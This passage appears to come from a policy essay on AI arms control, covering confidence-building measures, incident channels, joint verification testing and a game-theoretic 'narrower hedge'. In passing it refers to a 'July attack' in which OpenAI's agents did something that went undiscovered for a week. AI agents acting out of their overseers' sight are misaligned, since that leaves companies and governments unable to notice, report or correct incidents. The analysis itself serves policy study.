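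Confidence-building measures also remain a good precedent, since they require neither equal strength nor a way to count AI models. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time for AI arms control has come, but recommend such measures in the meantime. The July attack shows that an incident channel would need companies to notice and report incidents quickly. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, and a government cannot warn its rival about an incident it does not know about.

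Developing verification methods is worthwhile even if no treaty is in sight. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of joint testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The tests could show what a monitoring method detects, how many secrets it reveals and how quickly it provides warning, before governments commit to a position.

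Insurance can still work in a narrower form. Two of the four test-ban safeguards of 1963 paid for laboratories and better detection, which were useful without nuclear explosions. A government hedging on AI could likewise spend more on monitoring, computer security, defenses against biological attack and safer ways of testing models, and less on the most capable systems.

Suppose this narrower hedge cuts the risk from building to 0.1 percent but lowers the country's payoff against an unwilling rival from −2 to −6. Its expected payoff is 12*p* − 7, which is better than the full hedge at every value of *p* and better than negotiating alone up to about 0.72. If an unwilling rival's building creates a 1 percent risk anyway, the narrower hedge is the best policy when *p* is between about 0.31 and 0.74. Below that range, a government has more reason to build frontier systems, because holding back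 would do little to reduce the danger. The −6 assumes the country could recover from falling behind. If a lead in AI turned out to be permanent, the loss could be much larger.
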